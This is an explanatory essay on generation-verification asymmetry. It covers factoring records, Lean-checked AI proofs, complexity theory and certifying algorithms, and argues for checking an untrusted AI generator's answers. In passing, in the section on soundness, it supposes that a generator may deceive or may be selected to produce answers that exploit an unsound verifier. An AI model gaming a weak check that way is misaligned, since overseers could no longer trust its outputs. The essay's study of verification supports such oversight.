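# Generation-verification asymmetry: why check an AI's answers instead of building a reasoner that can be trusted

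## Two ways to trust a machine's answer

Generation-verification asymmetry is the gap between the work of finding an answer to a problem and the work of checking it. For many problems, checking takes far less work. This matters for artificial intelligence because a neural network consists of millions or billions of learned numbers, and reading them seldom gives anyone good reason to believe a particular output. People can still use the output if it is easy to check.

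Factoring whole numbers is the usual example. In September 2026, Weis posted *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), a web page with almost no prose. It gives a 270-digit number and two 135-digit numbers, p and q, with a note that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped find them. The large number comes from a series of challenges that RSA Security made by multiplying pairs of secret primes. Anyone can check the answer without trusting Weis or Claude, by multiplying p by q and comparing the result with the large number. If the digits match, the factorisation is right. Long multiplication takes 135 × 135, or 18,225, products of single digits, which a laptop finishes in a small fraction of a second.

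Finding p and q was much harder. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the work ran on idle GPUs (graphics processors). Weis's page gives no method or cost, but figures exist for RSA-260, a slightly smaller, 260-digit challenge number that Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored on 3 September. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, or more than thirteen years on a single GPU, at an estimated cost of $414,000, according to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a news item by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz. Lu used a known algorithm, the general number field sieve, which collects arithmetic relations (13.85 billion here) and then solves an enormous system of linear equations built from them.

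Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* appeared before Lu had explained any of this. He had only made a remark about paper and pencil, so the magazine guessed that he had tried one prime after another, and it reported that AI had seemingly played no part. Lu contradicted both points in his technical account of 9 September. He had used the sieve, and AI coding agents had helped to write and tune the GPU code. The factorisation was never in doubt, because one division was enough to confirm it on the day Lu posted it.

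Someone who wanted to believe Lu's factors without doing the division would have to check that the sieving code implements the algorithm correctly and that the processors ran it without a fault for two weeks. This is the *trusted reasoner* strategy, in which people believe a system's answers because of how its makers built it or because someone proved it correct. The alternative is to leave the system unexamined, trust only a small checking procedure, and run it on every answer.

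### The parts of a check

A *generator* is whatever produces a candidate answer. For RSA-896, the generator is Weis, Claude and the GPUs together. The second strategy treats the generator as untrusted, meaning that it might deceive as well as make mistakes.

The *specification* is the formal statement of what the answer must satisfy. Here it requires that p and q are whole numbers greater than 1 and that p × q = N, where N is RSA-896. The words "greater than 1" are easy to leave out, but without them 1 and N would count as a factorisation of any N. The specification doesn't require p and q to be prime, so anyone who needs them to be must add that condition and then test for it.

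A *verifier*, or checker, is a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate. In this case it multiplies and compares.

Some answers need extra information, called a *certificate* or witness, before a verifier can confirm them quickly. Suppose the question is whether RSA-896 has a factor greater than 1 and smaller than 6.4 × 10¹³⁴. The answer is yes, but a bare "yes" doesn't help a doubter confirm it. The number p is a certificate, because it lies in that range and a single division shows that it divides N. (Complexity theorists call the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable certificates NP.) Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives other examples. For certain optimisation problems, a large computer can provide a certificate that no better solution exists, and a phone can check it. A proposed solution to a differential equation needs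 no certificate, because one can substitute it into the equation and see whether it works, even if the solution was a guess.

*Soundness* means that the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, or does so only with a small probability that its designer can state. *Completeness* means that every right answer has some certificate that the verifier accepts. Checking a factorisation by full multiplication is both sound and complete. A verifier could instead compare only the last three digits. Weis's p ends in 919 and q in 489; the product of those endings is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. This verifier would be complete, since every true factorisation passes, but unsound, since any other pair of numbers with the same endings would pass too.

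The last term, the *trusted base*, means everything that must be correct for an accepted answer to be correct. For RSA-896 it includes the multiplication routine, the processor that runs it, and the reader's copy of RSA-896. The copy matters because Weis's page prints all three numbers, and a forger could have multiplied any two large primes and labelled the product "RSA-896". A careful reader therefore takes N from an independent copy of the challenge list. The advantage of checking the answer this way is that Claude, the GPUs and the factoring software all stay outside the trusted base.

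### A guarantee for every input, or for one answer

Write S(x, y) for "y is a correct answer to problem x". To trust a reasoner G without looking at its individual answers, one needs to know that

for every x, S(x, G(x)).

The claim covers problems that nobody has posed yet, and one exception makes it false. A user who checks an answer needs S(x, y) to hold only for the x and y in hand, even if the generator is wrong on every other problem. Computer scientists drew this contrast for ordinary software long before language models. The summary of a US National Science Foundation project on program checking, reproduced by Grantome, describes a checker's guarantee as covering only the particular input on which the program runs, and formal program verification as establishing correctness on all inputs before the program runs. A European project summary on CORDIS also describes correctness "per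 input" and allows the program under test to have any number of bugs.

It would be a mistake to conclude that checking avoids general claims altogether. Soundness is one:

for every x, y and certificate c, if the verifier accepts (x, y, c), then S(x, y).

So the user still relies on a statement about all inputs, but the statement is now about multiplication code instead of Lu's factoring code. Multiplication code is short, old and easy to test against independent implementations, and the factoring code is none of those things. The strategy helps only when the verifier is much simpler than the generator, because a verifier as complicated as the system it checks would be just as hard to trust.

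Checking also can't ensure a right answer, as a trusted reasoner can. A sound verifier rejects wrong answers, but the generator may never produce a right one. A mathematician can wait for another attempt, but an aircraft's control software may have to act within milliseconds, so proving in advance that it will act correctly is much more valuable.

### Trusted reasoners in AI, and the other arrangement

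Research on trusted reasoners in AI has taken at least two forms. In one, researchers built logical rules into differentiable networks, whose outputs change smoothly with their internal numbers, so the usual training methods apply. A rule such as "a parent of a parent is a grandparent" becomes arithmetic on degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If the network assigns 0.9 to "Ann is Bob's parent" and 0.8 to "Bob is Carl's parent", and the designers use multiplication for "and", the rule gives 0.72 for "Ann is Carl's grandparent". This approach is appealing because a person can inspect which rules and facts led to a conclusion. But the 0.9 and the 0.8 still come from training, and if the network has a fact wrong, the conclusion can be wrong even though the reasoning is easy to follow.

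Other researchers take a finished network and prove that it satisfies some property. For an image classifier, a typical property is that the label of a given picture stays the same when each pixel changes by at most some small amount ε. Such a proof covers far more inputs than testing could, but it doesn't show that the label is correct. A network that labels a photograph of a cat "dog", and still does so under every such change, satisfies the property.

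A different arrangement is now common in AI for mathematics, in which a language model proposes a proof and a symbolic program that involves no learning checks it. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, by Rousseau and Isaac Rudich (2026), is a rather pure example. The theorem is that some deterministic procedure finds the smallest prime factor of every $N$ in a number of steps that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $N$. The best previous bound of this kind was roughly $N^{1/5}$. Claude Opus 5.5 produced both the ideas and the proof, which is about 35,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. Rousseau and Rudich wrote the theorem's 13-line formal statement, made it as easy to audit as they could, and audited it, but did not read the proof.

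Neither author can vouch for the reasoning, and they say so. They vouch for 13 lines and leave Lean to check the other 35,000. This is a sensible use of two people's attention under the checking strategy, though it would be unacceptable under the trusted-reasoner strategy.

In practice, the theorem has not undercut the factoring example that opened this section. It bounds how the running time grows but leaves the constants open, so it does not provide a fast program. Eleven days later Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, still described encryption keys of 2048 bits and above as secure. Fast factoring would threaten RSA encryption, which depends on factors being hard to find, but multiplying a stranger's factors would still show whether they were right. The case for checking an untrusted generator would therefore still hold, because it depends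 only on the check being easy.

### Sutton's verification principle

In *Verification, The Key to AI*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2001) proposed the Verification Principle, under which an AI can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it can check that knowledge itself. He argued that if the system cannot tell whether it is working properly, people have to do so, and it can never grow beyond what they can monitor.

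Sutton took his evidence from chess. Many early chess programs contained hand-written advice on which moves suit which positions. As programmers added rules, the rules interacted in unforeseen ways and the programs became brittle. Programs that searched ahead replaced them. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scored each possible move by exploring the positions it led to, so nobody had to tell it which moves were good. Sutton contrasted this with the large hand-built knowledge bases of the time, such as CYC, which could contain the statement that birds have wings but had no way to check whether it was true.

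He also noted the limits of the chess example. Deep Blue could not search to the end of the game, so it scored positions with a formula that people had tuned and the machine never tested. That formula was part of the trusted base. Sutton considered TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, better because it assessed and improved its own formula.

Sutton's principle differs somewhat from the argument for checking untrusted generators. He wanted the verifier inside the system so that people would have less maintenance to do, but a user who distrusts a system has little reason to trust its checks on itself. The two positions are closest when the check depends on something outside the system. In a companion note written a day earlier, Sutton (2001) asked how a robot could verify that it had recognised a chair. It can do so by trying to sit, but not by using a visual chair detector, because the detector's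 reliability is what is in question.

### Sound, cheap, and about the right question

Three conditions must hold before a check can replace trust in the generator. First, the check must be sound even against the worst answer a generator could offer, not just against typical mistakes. If someone keeps Weis's p and replaces q with a random number, the verifier that compares three digits wrongly accepts the result about one time in a thousand. But it wrongly accepts the pair 919 and 489 every time, and a generator trained or selected to get its answers accepted will tend to produce such pairs.

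The check must also be easy to carry out, and many are not. In his note, Sutton points out that writing "there is a book on the table" takes a moment, while even part of verifying it involves all the sights and sensations of picking the book up. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it, but learning whether it benefits people in general would take years. Sometimes the work of checking can be done in advance. Checking the final answer to a competition problem is trivial with the answer key, though someone had to produce the key.

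Finally, the check must address the user's actual question. Multiplying p by q shows that they are factors of RSA-896, but not whether Claude found them, when, or at what price. It also doesn't show whether the owner of a 2048-bit key should replace it. The owner needs an estimate for that, such as the one in Cook's *New RSA number factored*, which puts the effort of breaking such a key at roughly ten billion times that of factoring RSA-260. That estimate rests on assumptions about future algorithms and quantum computers that multiplication can't test.

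## What complexity theory proves about finding and checking

Factoring a number like RSA-896 is hard with the methods people know. Proving that a problem is hard requires ruling out every method, including those nobody has thought of, and complexity theorists have done this for surprisingly few problems. But they have proved a good deal about how finding and checking relate, some of it without relying on unproved assumptions.

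### P, NP and fifty numbers

Complexity theorists measure how the number of steps a procedure takes grows with the length of its input. A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if, on inputs of length n, it takes at most a constant times a fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some procedure answers in polynomial time.

A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if it has a verifier V(x, w) that runs in time polynomial in the length of x and meets two requirements:

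- If the answer for x is "yes", V accepts some certificate w whose length is at most a fixed power of the length of x.
- If the answer is "no", V rejects every w.

These are completeness and soundness again. The definition does not specify how to find w, and it does not require a certificate for a "no" answer. Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class coNP. Every problem in P is also in NP, because V can ignore w and solve the problem itself.

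An example of the subset-sum problem is to decide whether some of 50 given whole numbers add up to exactly a given target. If some do, the certificate is the list of those numbers, and checking it takes at most 49 additions and a comparison. The naive way to find it is to try all 2⁵⁰ subsets, about 1.1 quadrillion, which would take about 13 days at a billion subsets a second.

A better method, called meet-in-the-middle, splits the numbers into two groups of 25. It lists the 2²⁵ totals that the first group can make, about 34 million entries, and sorts them. For each total s from the second group, it looks up the target minus s in the sorted list. Each lookup takes about 25 comparisons, so the whole search needs fewer than a billion, and a laptop can finish it in a minute or so. The naive count therefore greatly overstates how hard the problem is. But the work still grows exponentially with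 the better method. With 100 numbers, the list has 2⁵⁰ entries, while the check has grown only from 49 additions to 99.

Subset-sum is also *NP-complete*, meaning it is in NP and every other NP problem translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for subset-sum would therefore put every NP problem in P.

### From yes-or-no answers to solutions

P and NP contain yes-or-no problems, but a user usually wants the solution itself. For many problems the difference hardly matters. *Satisfiability*, for example, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables makes a logical formula true. With a black box that decides this correctly for any formula, n + 1 questions are enough to find a solution if one exists.

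For example, the box answers "yes" when asked whether the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not a or not c)" has a solution. Setting a to true reduces the formula to "c and not c", so the box answers "no", and a must be false. With a false, setting b to true gets a "yes", and then setting c to true gets another. These four questions produce the solution a false, b true and c true, and substituting it into the formula confirms it.

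The final substitution also catches the error if the box falsely reports that a formula has a solution, because the procedure then ends with an assignment that fails the check. It doesn't catch a false "no" to the opening question. Yes-or-no questions can find factors in much the same way. An 896-bit number such as RSA-896 has a factor below 2⁴⁴⁸, so repeated halving finds its smallest factor with about 448 questions of the form "is there a factor between 2 and k?"

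Complexity theorists call such a procedure a *search-to-decision reduction*, and every NP-complete problem has one. Bellare and Goldwasser (1994), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, showed that some other NP problems probably do not. Their proof assumes that the problems solvable in double-exponential time (2 raised to some multiple of 2ⁿ) differ from those whose "yes" answers can be checked in that time. This assumption is a scaled-up relative of P ≠ NP, and is stronger. Under this assumption, they constructed an NP problem for which no kind of certificate can be found in polynomial time, even with a perfect yes-or-no box. Earlier results had ruled out only particular kinds of certificate.

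That problem is artificial. They proposed quadratic residuosity as a natural candidate. It asks whether x is a square modulo N, meaning that some y² leaves remainder x when divided by N. Such a y is a certificate, but a method for finding square roots would also factor N. For instance, 4 has the roots 2 and 9 modulo 77, since 9² = 81 = 77 + 4. Their difference, 7, and their sum, 11, are the factors of 77. Nobody knows how to factor N from the yes-or-no answers alone.

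So an untrusted generator may need to do more to produce a certificate than to produce the answer. A system could answer every question of this kind correctly and still be unable to produce a certificate for a checker to verify.

### Checking an unfinished answer

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a checker closely related to the yes-or-no box helps a language model meet a constraint. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the task is to produce a string that satisfies the constraint and that the model has some chance of writing. An ordinary verifier checks only finished strings, but the paper's *process verifier* checks unfinished ones, accepting a beginning exactly when some continuation would satisfy the constraint.

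In their simplest example, the "model" flips a fair coin for each of D bits, and the only acceptable string is all zeros. Generating whole strings and discarding the bad ones takes D × 2ᴰ calls to the model on average. A process verifier can reject each wrong bit immediately, which reduces the average to 2D. For D = 20, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

The process verifier in this example only has to look for a 1. For the harder problem of subset-sum, Botta and colleagues encoded a choice of numbers as a string of bits, each recording whether to include one number. One can check a finished string in polynomial time, but they proved that generating one that solves the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. With a perfect process verifier, one can generate a solution for 50 numbers in at most 100 trials by trying both values at each position and keeping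 one that the verifier accepts.

This procedure works like the one for satisfiability and has the same limitation. To judge a partial solution, the process verifier must decide whether some of the remaining numbers add up to the remaining total, which is itself a subset-sum problem. Unless P = NP, no perfect process verifier for this task runs in polynomial time. The theorem shows how much a perfect verifier would help, but the process verifiers that developers train in practice make mistakes.

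In a third construction, even a perfect process verifier doesn't help. The string must contain an even number of 1s. Every unfinished string has an even completion, so the process verifier accepts them all. The model writes D − 1 random bits and then adds a last bit that makes the count odd, unless the earlier bits match one secret string. Botta and colleagues proved that any algorithm needs at least 2ᴰ⁻¹ calls on average for some choice of the secret. The difficulty comes from not knowing the generator, so a better check of the constraint can't remove it.

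### Levin's universal search

Given a program that checks finished answers, we can in principle build one that finds correct answers at most a constant factor slower than any other method. Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Stephen Cook, published this theorem in 1973. According to *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), he did not indicate how to prove it.

The idea is easiest to see with two methods. If someone has two programs for a problem and doesn't know which is faster, running both in parallel costs at most twice the time of the faster one, as the guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* points out. Levin's search does the same with every possible program:

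1. Write programs as strings of bits, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another.
2. In round k, run every program of length ℓ ≤ k for 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps, so that short programs get more time.
3. Give each program's output to the verifier, and count the checking time as part of that program's steps.
4. Stop when the verifier accepts something. Otherwise go on to round k + 1.

With the language in step 1, all of round k takes at most 2ᵏ steps. If a program of ℓ bits finds and checks a solution in t steps, it succeeds by about round ℓ + log₂ t. By then the search has taken at most 4 × 2ˡ × t steps, ignoring the overhead of simulating programs. The factor 2ˡ counts as a constant because it depends on the program, not on the problem instance.

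Levin's search works without identifying a good program in advance. Most of the programs it runs are nonsense, and some output wrong answers, but the verifier rejects those answers. If P = NP, the search already solves every satisfiable formula in polynomial time, even though nobody has identified the program that makes it fast. On a formula with no solution, the search runs forever.

The constant makes all this useless in practice. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, gives the example of a program about 10 bytes long. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so the search gives this program roughly one step in 2⁸⁰. If the program could solve the problem in a microsecond alone, the search would take about 38 billion years to finish running it. Useful programs are usually far longer than 10 bytes.

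Trevisan also proved that nobody can reduce the slowdown to a polynomial in the program's length unless P = NP. For any satisfiable formula, there is a program that prints a solution stored in its code. This program is about as long as the formula and runs almost instantly. A universal search with only a polynomial slowdown would therefore find a solution to every satisfiable formula in polynomial time.

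Levin is less pessimistic about the constant. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) argues that human brains must contain some fairly efficient general method of guessing, because they evolved for life in the trees and yet can prove theorems. Each wasted bit in the programming language doubles the running time, but he suspects that a language with very little waste may exist. He leaves open whether some NP-complete search problem has an algorithm that nobody could make ten times faster, even on just an infinite subset of the inputs.

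A neural network now often replaces Levin's list of programs. It proposes likely candidates early, and the verifier still rejects wrong ones. But unlike Levin's search, this approach has no theorem guaranteeing that it takes at most a constant factor longer than the best possible method.

### When only the check is certain to finish

Levin's search can run forever when there is nothing to find. In the study of computer programs, the same problem leads to a proof that finding is harder than checking, and the proof requires no assumption about P and NP.

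Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compared two kinds of tool in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. An *analyser* takes a program and returns an assertion about it, for example that its output always lies between 1 and 5. A *verifier*, in their sense, takes a program and a proposed assertion and answers "true" or "don't know". Both tools must always finish. They asked when one can convert either tool into the other without losing any assertion that the original could establish.

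An analyser can always be used to check a proposed assertion, by running it and seeing whether its result implies the assertion. A verifier can be used as an analyser if the list of possible assertions is finite and the verifier is reasonable, meaning roughly that it can prove something about every program and respects simple logical consequences. In that case, one can submit every assertion on the list to the verifier and keep the strongest that passes.

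With infinitely many assertions, the conversion can fail. Suppose there is one assertion for each n, "this program, started on input 0, stops within n steps", plus a trivial assertion that holds for every program. The verifier can check an assertion about n steps by running the program for that many steps and seeing whether it stops. An equally capable analyser would have to return the exact number of steps for every program that stops, and the trivial assertion for every program that doesn't. It could then decide whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

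This result is unconditional, but the comparison ignores running time, so checking a finite list of 2⁵⁰ assertions counts as equivalent to checking one, although going through the list could take years. The theorem also allows a search that tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which will find n for every program that stops. It rules out a search that does this and is also certain to finish, even when the program never stops.

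### P ≠ NP, and what it would leave open

For problems that a finder can solve by trying every possibility, such as subset-sum, the claim that finding takes far more work than checking amounts to P ≠ NP. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), the question was still open on 28 November 2026.

A proof that P = NP, or that it doesn't, would settle less than popular accounts suggest. If P = NP, the gap between finding and checking would close in theory, but the fastest method for an NP-complete problem might still take n¹⁰⁰ steps. For n = 50 that is about 10¹⁷⁰ steps, far more than the 10¹⁵ subsets in the naive search, so the gap would be as wide as before in practice.

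P ≠ NP concerns *worst-case* hardness. If it is true, every polynomial-time method for subset-sum fails on some inputs, but those inputs might be rare or peculiar. The problem is easy, for instance, when the 50 numbers are all below 1,000. No total then exceeds 50,000, and a program can work through the numbers one by one, marking in a table which totals are reachable, in about 2.5 million steps. P ≠ NP therefore gives no reason to expect a neural network to fail on most of the subset-sum problems its users bring, and its success on them would not be evidence against P ≠ NP.

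*Average-case* hardness is a stronger claim. It requires a way of drawing random instances such that every efficient method fails on a substantial share of them. Nobody has derived this from P ≠ NP. Trevisan and Andrej Bogdanov proved that a broad class of attempted derivations could succeed only if the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a tower of complexity classes built on top of NP, and most theorists believe its levels are distinct.

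Cryptography also requires that someone be able to create a hard instance together with its solution. The usual way to formalize this is a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. A function f is hard to invert if, given f(x) for a random x of length n, every efficient method's chance of finding an input that produces f(x) eventually falls below 1/n^k for every fixed k as n grows. Multiplying two random primes of equal length is a candidate, since whoever picks the primes already knows the factors that anyone else would have to find.

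If one-way functions exist, then some NP problems are hard on average, and if some NP problems are hard on average, then P ≠ NP. Neither converse has been proved. RSA encryption relies on one particular function being one-way, and a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that it is.

The checking strategy does not depend on any of these claims, as the factoring example showed. Hardness matters only because it explains why anyone would want an untrusted generator. If a short, well-understood program could find the answers quickly, people would use it instead.

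### Two hardness assumptions that fell

In October 2026, two widely used hardness assumptions turned out to be false. They came from fine-grained complexity, which compares running times inside P. One concerned 3SUM, which asks whether three of n given numbers add up to zero and takes about n² steps by the textbook method. The other concerned all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), which asks for the shortest distance between every two points of a network with n points. Its textbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had sped both up only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Theorists had come to assume that nobody could lower either exponent, and they used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard.

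In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered both. For whole numbers of moderate size, their algorithms solve 3SUM in at most a constant times n¹·⁹⁹⁹² steps and APSP in at most a constant times n²·⁹⁹⁹⁵. Even if the old and new constants were equal, the new 3SUM exponent would save less than 2% of the steps for a billion numbers, and saving half would take around 10³⁷⁶ numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the new constants as enormous, so no route planner will run faster because of this. But the assumptions ruled out any reduction in the exponents, however small, so they are false.

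The proof used the same work that had supported the assumptions. Theorists had shown how to translate 3SUM and APSP into a problem about triangles in networks, and had concluded that the triangle problem must be hard too. But the translation also means that a faster algorithm for the triangle problem gives faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. The new method solves the triangle problem faster in networks where one of three groups of points is much smaller than the others. Counting the triangles in such a network amounts to computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. An older algorithm by Don Coppersmith computes all the entries through a branching recursion. The new method follows only the branches that contribute to the selected entries, and those entries share enough branches to reduce the total computation.

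Claude found the algorithm after an Anthropic employee asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. Their security depended on the average-case hardness of a related problem, Zero-k-Clique. The model instead developed an attack on that problem, first for average cases and then for the worst case, writing 16 million tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had earlier tried similar approaches without success, simplified and extended the result. Claude later certified the main theorems in Lean.

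The episode is a reason for caution in treating years of failed attempts as evidence that a problem is hard. Experts had come to see the triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that "the evidence seemed good". Belief in P ≠ NP also rests partly on failed attempts, though over a much wider range of problems. The new algorithms don't bear on it directly, because 3SUM and APSP were already in P. They also don't refute the strong exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that no method for satisfiability is substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

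For both 3SUM and APSP, checking an answer still takes fewer steps than finding one. A verifier can confirm a "yes" to 3SUM with two additions, by checking that three given numbers add up to zero. Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite earlier work that also provides certificates for "no", which a verifier can check in about n¹·⁵ steps, and certificates for APSP, which take about n²·⁶⁹ steps. Satisfiability has no comparable certificate for "no" unless the verifier may use randomness, and they take this difference as a sign that satisfiability may need other techniques.

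## Proving the reasoner correct or checking each answer

Programmers had to decide how to trust complicated software long before neural networks were common. For several kinds of program, they have tried both proving the program correct and checking each answer. The most direct comparison comes from CompCert, a compiler whose developers proved some parts correct and checked the output of others. Earlier work on checking started with programs that return only an answer.

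### Checking a program with its own answers

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, gave the checking strategy an exact definition. Their checker receives a program P, which should compute some function f, and a single input x. It may run P on x and on other inputs, and it must meet two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with high probability.
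- If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects with high probability, whatever P does elsewhere.

If P(x) is right but P has a bug on some other input, the checker may either accept the answer or report a bug. Not counting the time spent on its calls to P, the checker must run substantially faster than P, so it can't just compute f again by the same method.

The extra runs help because correct answers to related inputs must satisfy known equations. Suppose P multiplies its input by a fixed large number a and returns the remainder modulo N. To check P(x), the checker picks a random r and tests whether P(x + r) = P(x) + P(r), modulo N. If P is wrong on x but right on 99% of inputs, it will be right on both r and x + r at least 98% of the time, and the equation will then fail. After five rounds with fresh values of r, the chance of missing the error is at most 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion.

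But a program that always returns 0 passes every round, because 0 = 0 + 0. The checker needs another test to rule it out, such as checking that P(r + 1) − P(r) = a for random r. The method therefore requires equations that only the right function satisfies, and many functions have no convenient ones. Its advantage is that P needs no changes.

### Certificates for a greatest common divisor

A *certifying algorithm* returns a certificate with every answer, which makes the answer easier to check. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses the greatest common divisor as an introductory example.

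Suppose a program claims that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, and supplies the certificate

21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071.

The checker divides 1071 by 21 and gets 51, and divides 462 by 21 and gets 22. Neither division leaves a remainder, so 21 is a common divisor. It then confirms that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 = 3234 − 3213 = 21. Any common divisor of 1071 and 462 divides both products, so it also divides their difference, which is 21. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 21.

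The two divisions and the identity catch different mistakes. If the program returned 7, both divisions would succeed, but no multipliers could satisfy the identity, because every sum of integer multiples of 1071 and 462 is a multiple of 21. If it returned 42, doubling the two multipliers would satisfy the identity, but 42 does not divide 1071.

Nothing in this argument depends on how the program found its numbers. It probably used Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders:

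1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21

The last remainder before zero is 21. Rearranging the first two lines gives 21 = 462 − 3 × 147 = 462 − 3 × (1071 − 2 × 462), which is the certificate. Checking saves little time here, since Euclid's algorithm is fast, but it removes the need to trust the program.

### The faulty planarity test

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who helped write the paper, came to certifying algorithms through a bug in the planarity test in LEDA, their library of algorithms. A graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges), and it is *planar* if someone can draw it on paper without edges crossing.

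In 1991, LEDA gained a planarity test based on a well-known algorithm by John Hopcroft and Robert Tarjan. The algorithm was correct, and the developers had tried their implementation on a small number of graphs. In 1993, a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a planar drawing of it. The developers needed some days to find the mistake in the code.

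More testing might have found it sooner, but as Schmidt points out in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, testing requires inputs with known answers, and people write such programs because the answers are hard to get.

Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that the program should justify its answer. It already returned an embedding for planar graphs, and they made it return a forbidden subgraph for non-planar ones. Kazimierz Kuratowski had proved that every non-planar graph contains one of two patterns, possibly with extra vertices along the edges. In one pattern, called K₅, five vertices are all joined to each other. In the other, K₃,₃, each of three vertices is joined to each of three others.

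For a claimed K₅, the checker follows ten paths through the graph and confirms that they connect every pair of the five vertices and meet only at those vertices. Euler's formula shows why this rules out a planar drawing. It states that a connected planar drawing with n vertices, m edges and f faces (regions, including the outside) satisfies n + f = m + 2. K₅ has 5 vertices and 10 edges, so a planar drawing would need 7 faces. But each face has at least three edges around it and each edge borders at most two faces, so 10 edges allow at most 6 faces.

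Euler's formula also provides the check for planar graphs. The certificate lists each vertex's neighbours in counterclockwise order rather than giving a drawing, because testing a drawing for crossings in linear time is not trivial. The checker arrives at a vertex along an edge, leaves by the next edge in that vertex's list, and continues until it closes a circuit. It repeats this until it has followed every edge in both directions, then uses the number of circuits as f, the number of faces. For a triangle b, c, d with one extra edge from b to a and another from d to e, it finds two circuits, which satisfies the formula because 5 vertices plus 2 faces equals 5 edges plus 2. A connected graph passes this test only if the listed order belongs to a planar drawing.

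To trust the answers, a user needs to understand these arguments but not Kuratowski's theorem, which is much harder. The theorem matters for completeness, because it guarantees that every non-planar graph has a certificate. If it were false, the program would sometimes be unable to justify a right answer, but the checker still wouldn't accept a wrong one.

The repair made the running time quadratic instead of linear, so a graph ten times as large could take a hundred times as long. Fast methods for finding the forbidden subgraph existed, but Mehlhorn and Näher thought them too complicated to implement. They used a simple method that goes through the edges and deletes each one if the rest of the graph is still non-planar. This method relied on the planarity test at every step, so a bug in the test could ruin the certificate, but the checker would then reject it. Mehlhorn and Näher later developed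 a linear-time method.

McConnell and colleagues count more than a hundred certifying algorithms and argue that only algorithms of this kind are satisfactory for complex tasks. They also prove that any deterministic program can produce a weak kind of certificate with at most a constant-factor slowdown, but the construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct. A user with an untrusted generator doesn't have that proof, so someone must find a natural certificate for the particular problem. McConnell and colleagues describe finding such certificates as an art that is still developing.

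### An algebra system that nobody has to trust

Computer algebra systems such as Maple can solve equations, factor polynomials and integrate, but they make mistakes. In an example from Kaliszyk and Wiedijk, Maple's symbolic method leads to 0.41 for the integral of exp(−(x − 1)²)/√x from zero to infinity, while its numerical method gives 1.97. The smaller value can't be right, because the part of the integral between 0 and 1 is already at least 2/e, or about 0.74. On that interval, the exponential is at least 1/e and the integral of 1/√x is 2.

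Proof assistants have the opposite problem. They accept only steps that follow from their logical rules, so their results are reliable, but even routine calculation is laborious. In *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple*, Harrison and Théry (1998) connected Maple to the proof assistant HOL. Maple searches for an answer, and HOL proves that the answer is right. Harrison and Théry relate this division of work to the class NP.

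Suppose a user of HOL needs the integral of sin³x. Finding it takes some ingenuity, but Maple can propose

−⅓ sin²x cos x − ⅔ cos x.

HOL differentiates this expression with rules it has already proved and gets ⅓ sin³x + ⅔ sin x (1 − cos²x). Since 1 − cos²x = sin²x, the total is sin³x, as required. The resulting theorem doesn't mention Maple, and an error in Maple could not have made it false. Accepting Maple's answers as extra axioms would have been less work, but then one wrong integral could have made any statement provable.

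Checking each answer works best where an operation is hard but its inverse is easy. For example, an integral can be checked by differentiating it, and a factorization by multiplying the factors. *Combination and certification of proof tools* (Harrison, 2013) covers several other kinds of tool whose results a prover can certify, including satisfiability solvers.

### Proof-carrying code

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied the checking strategy to a case where the answer is a program. An operating system receives network packets, and an application that wants only some of them can supply a *packet filter*, a small program that picks those out. Filters are fastest when they run inside the operating system, but a malicious or faulty filter there could overwrite any of the system's memory.

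Necula and Lee's solution is *proof-carrying code*:

1. The operating system publishes a safety policy. For packet filters, the policy allowed reading only the packet and a small scratch area, and writing only to the scratch area.
2. The supplier sends the filter together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The operating system computes, from the filter's instructions, a logical formula that must be true if the filter is safe.
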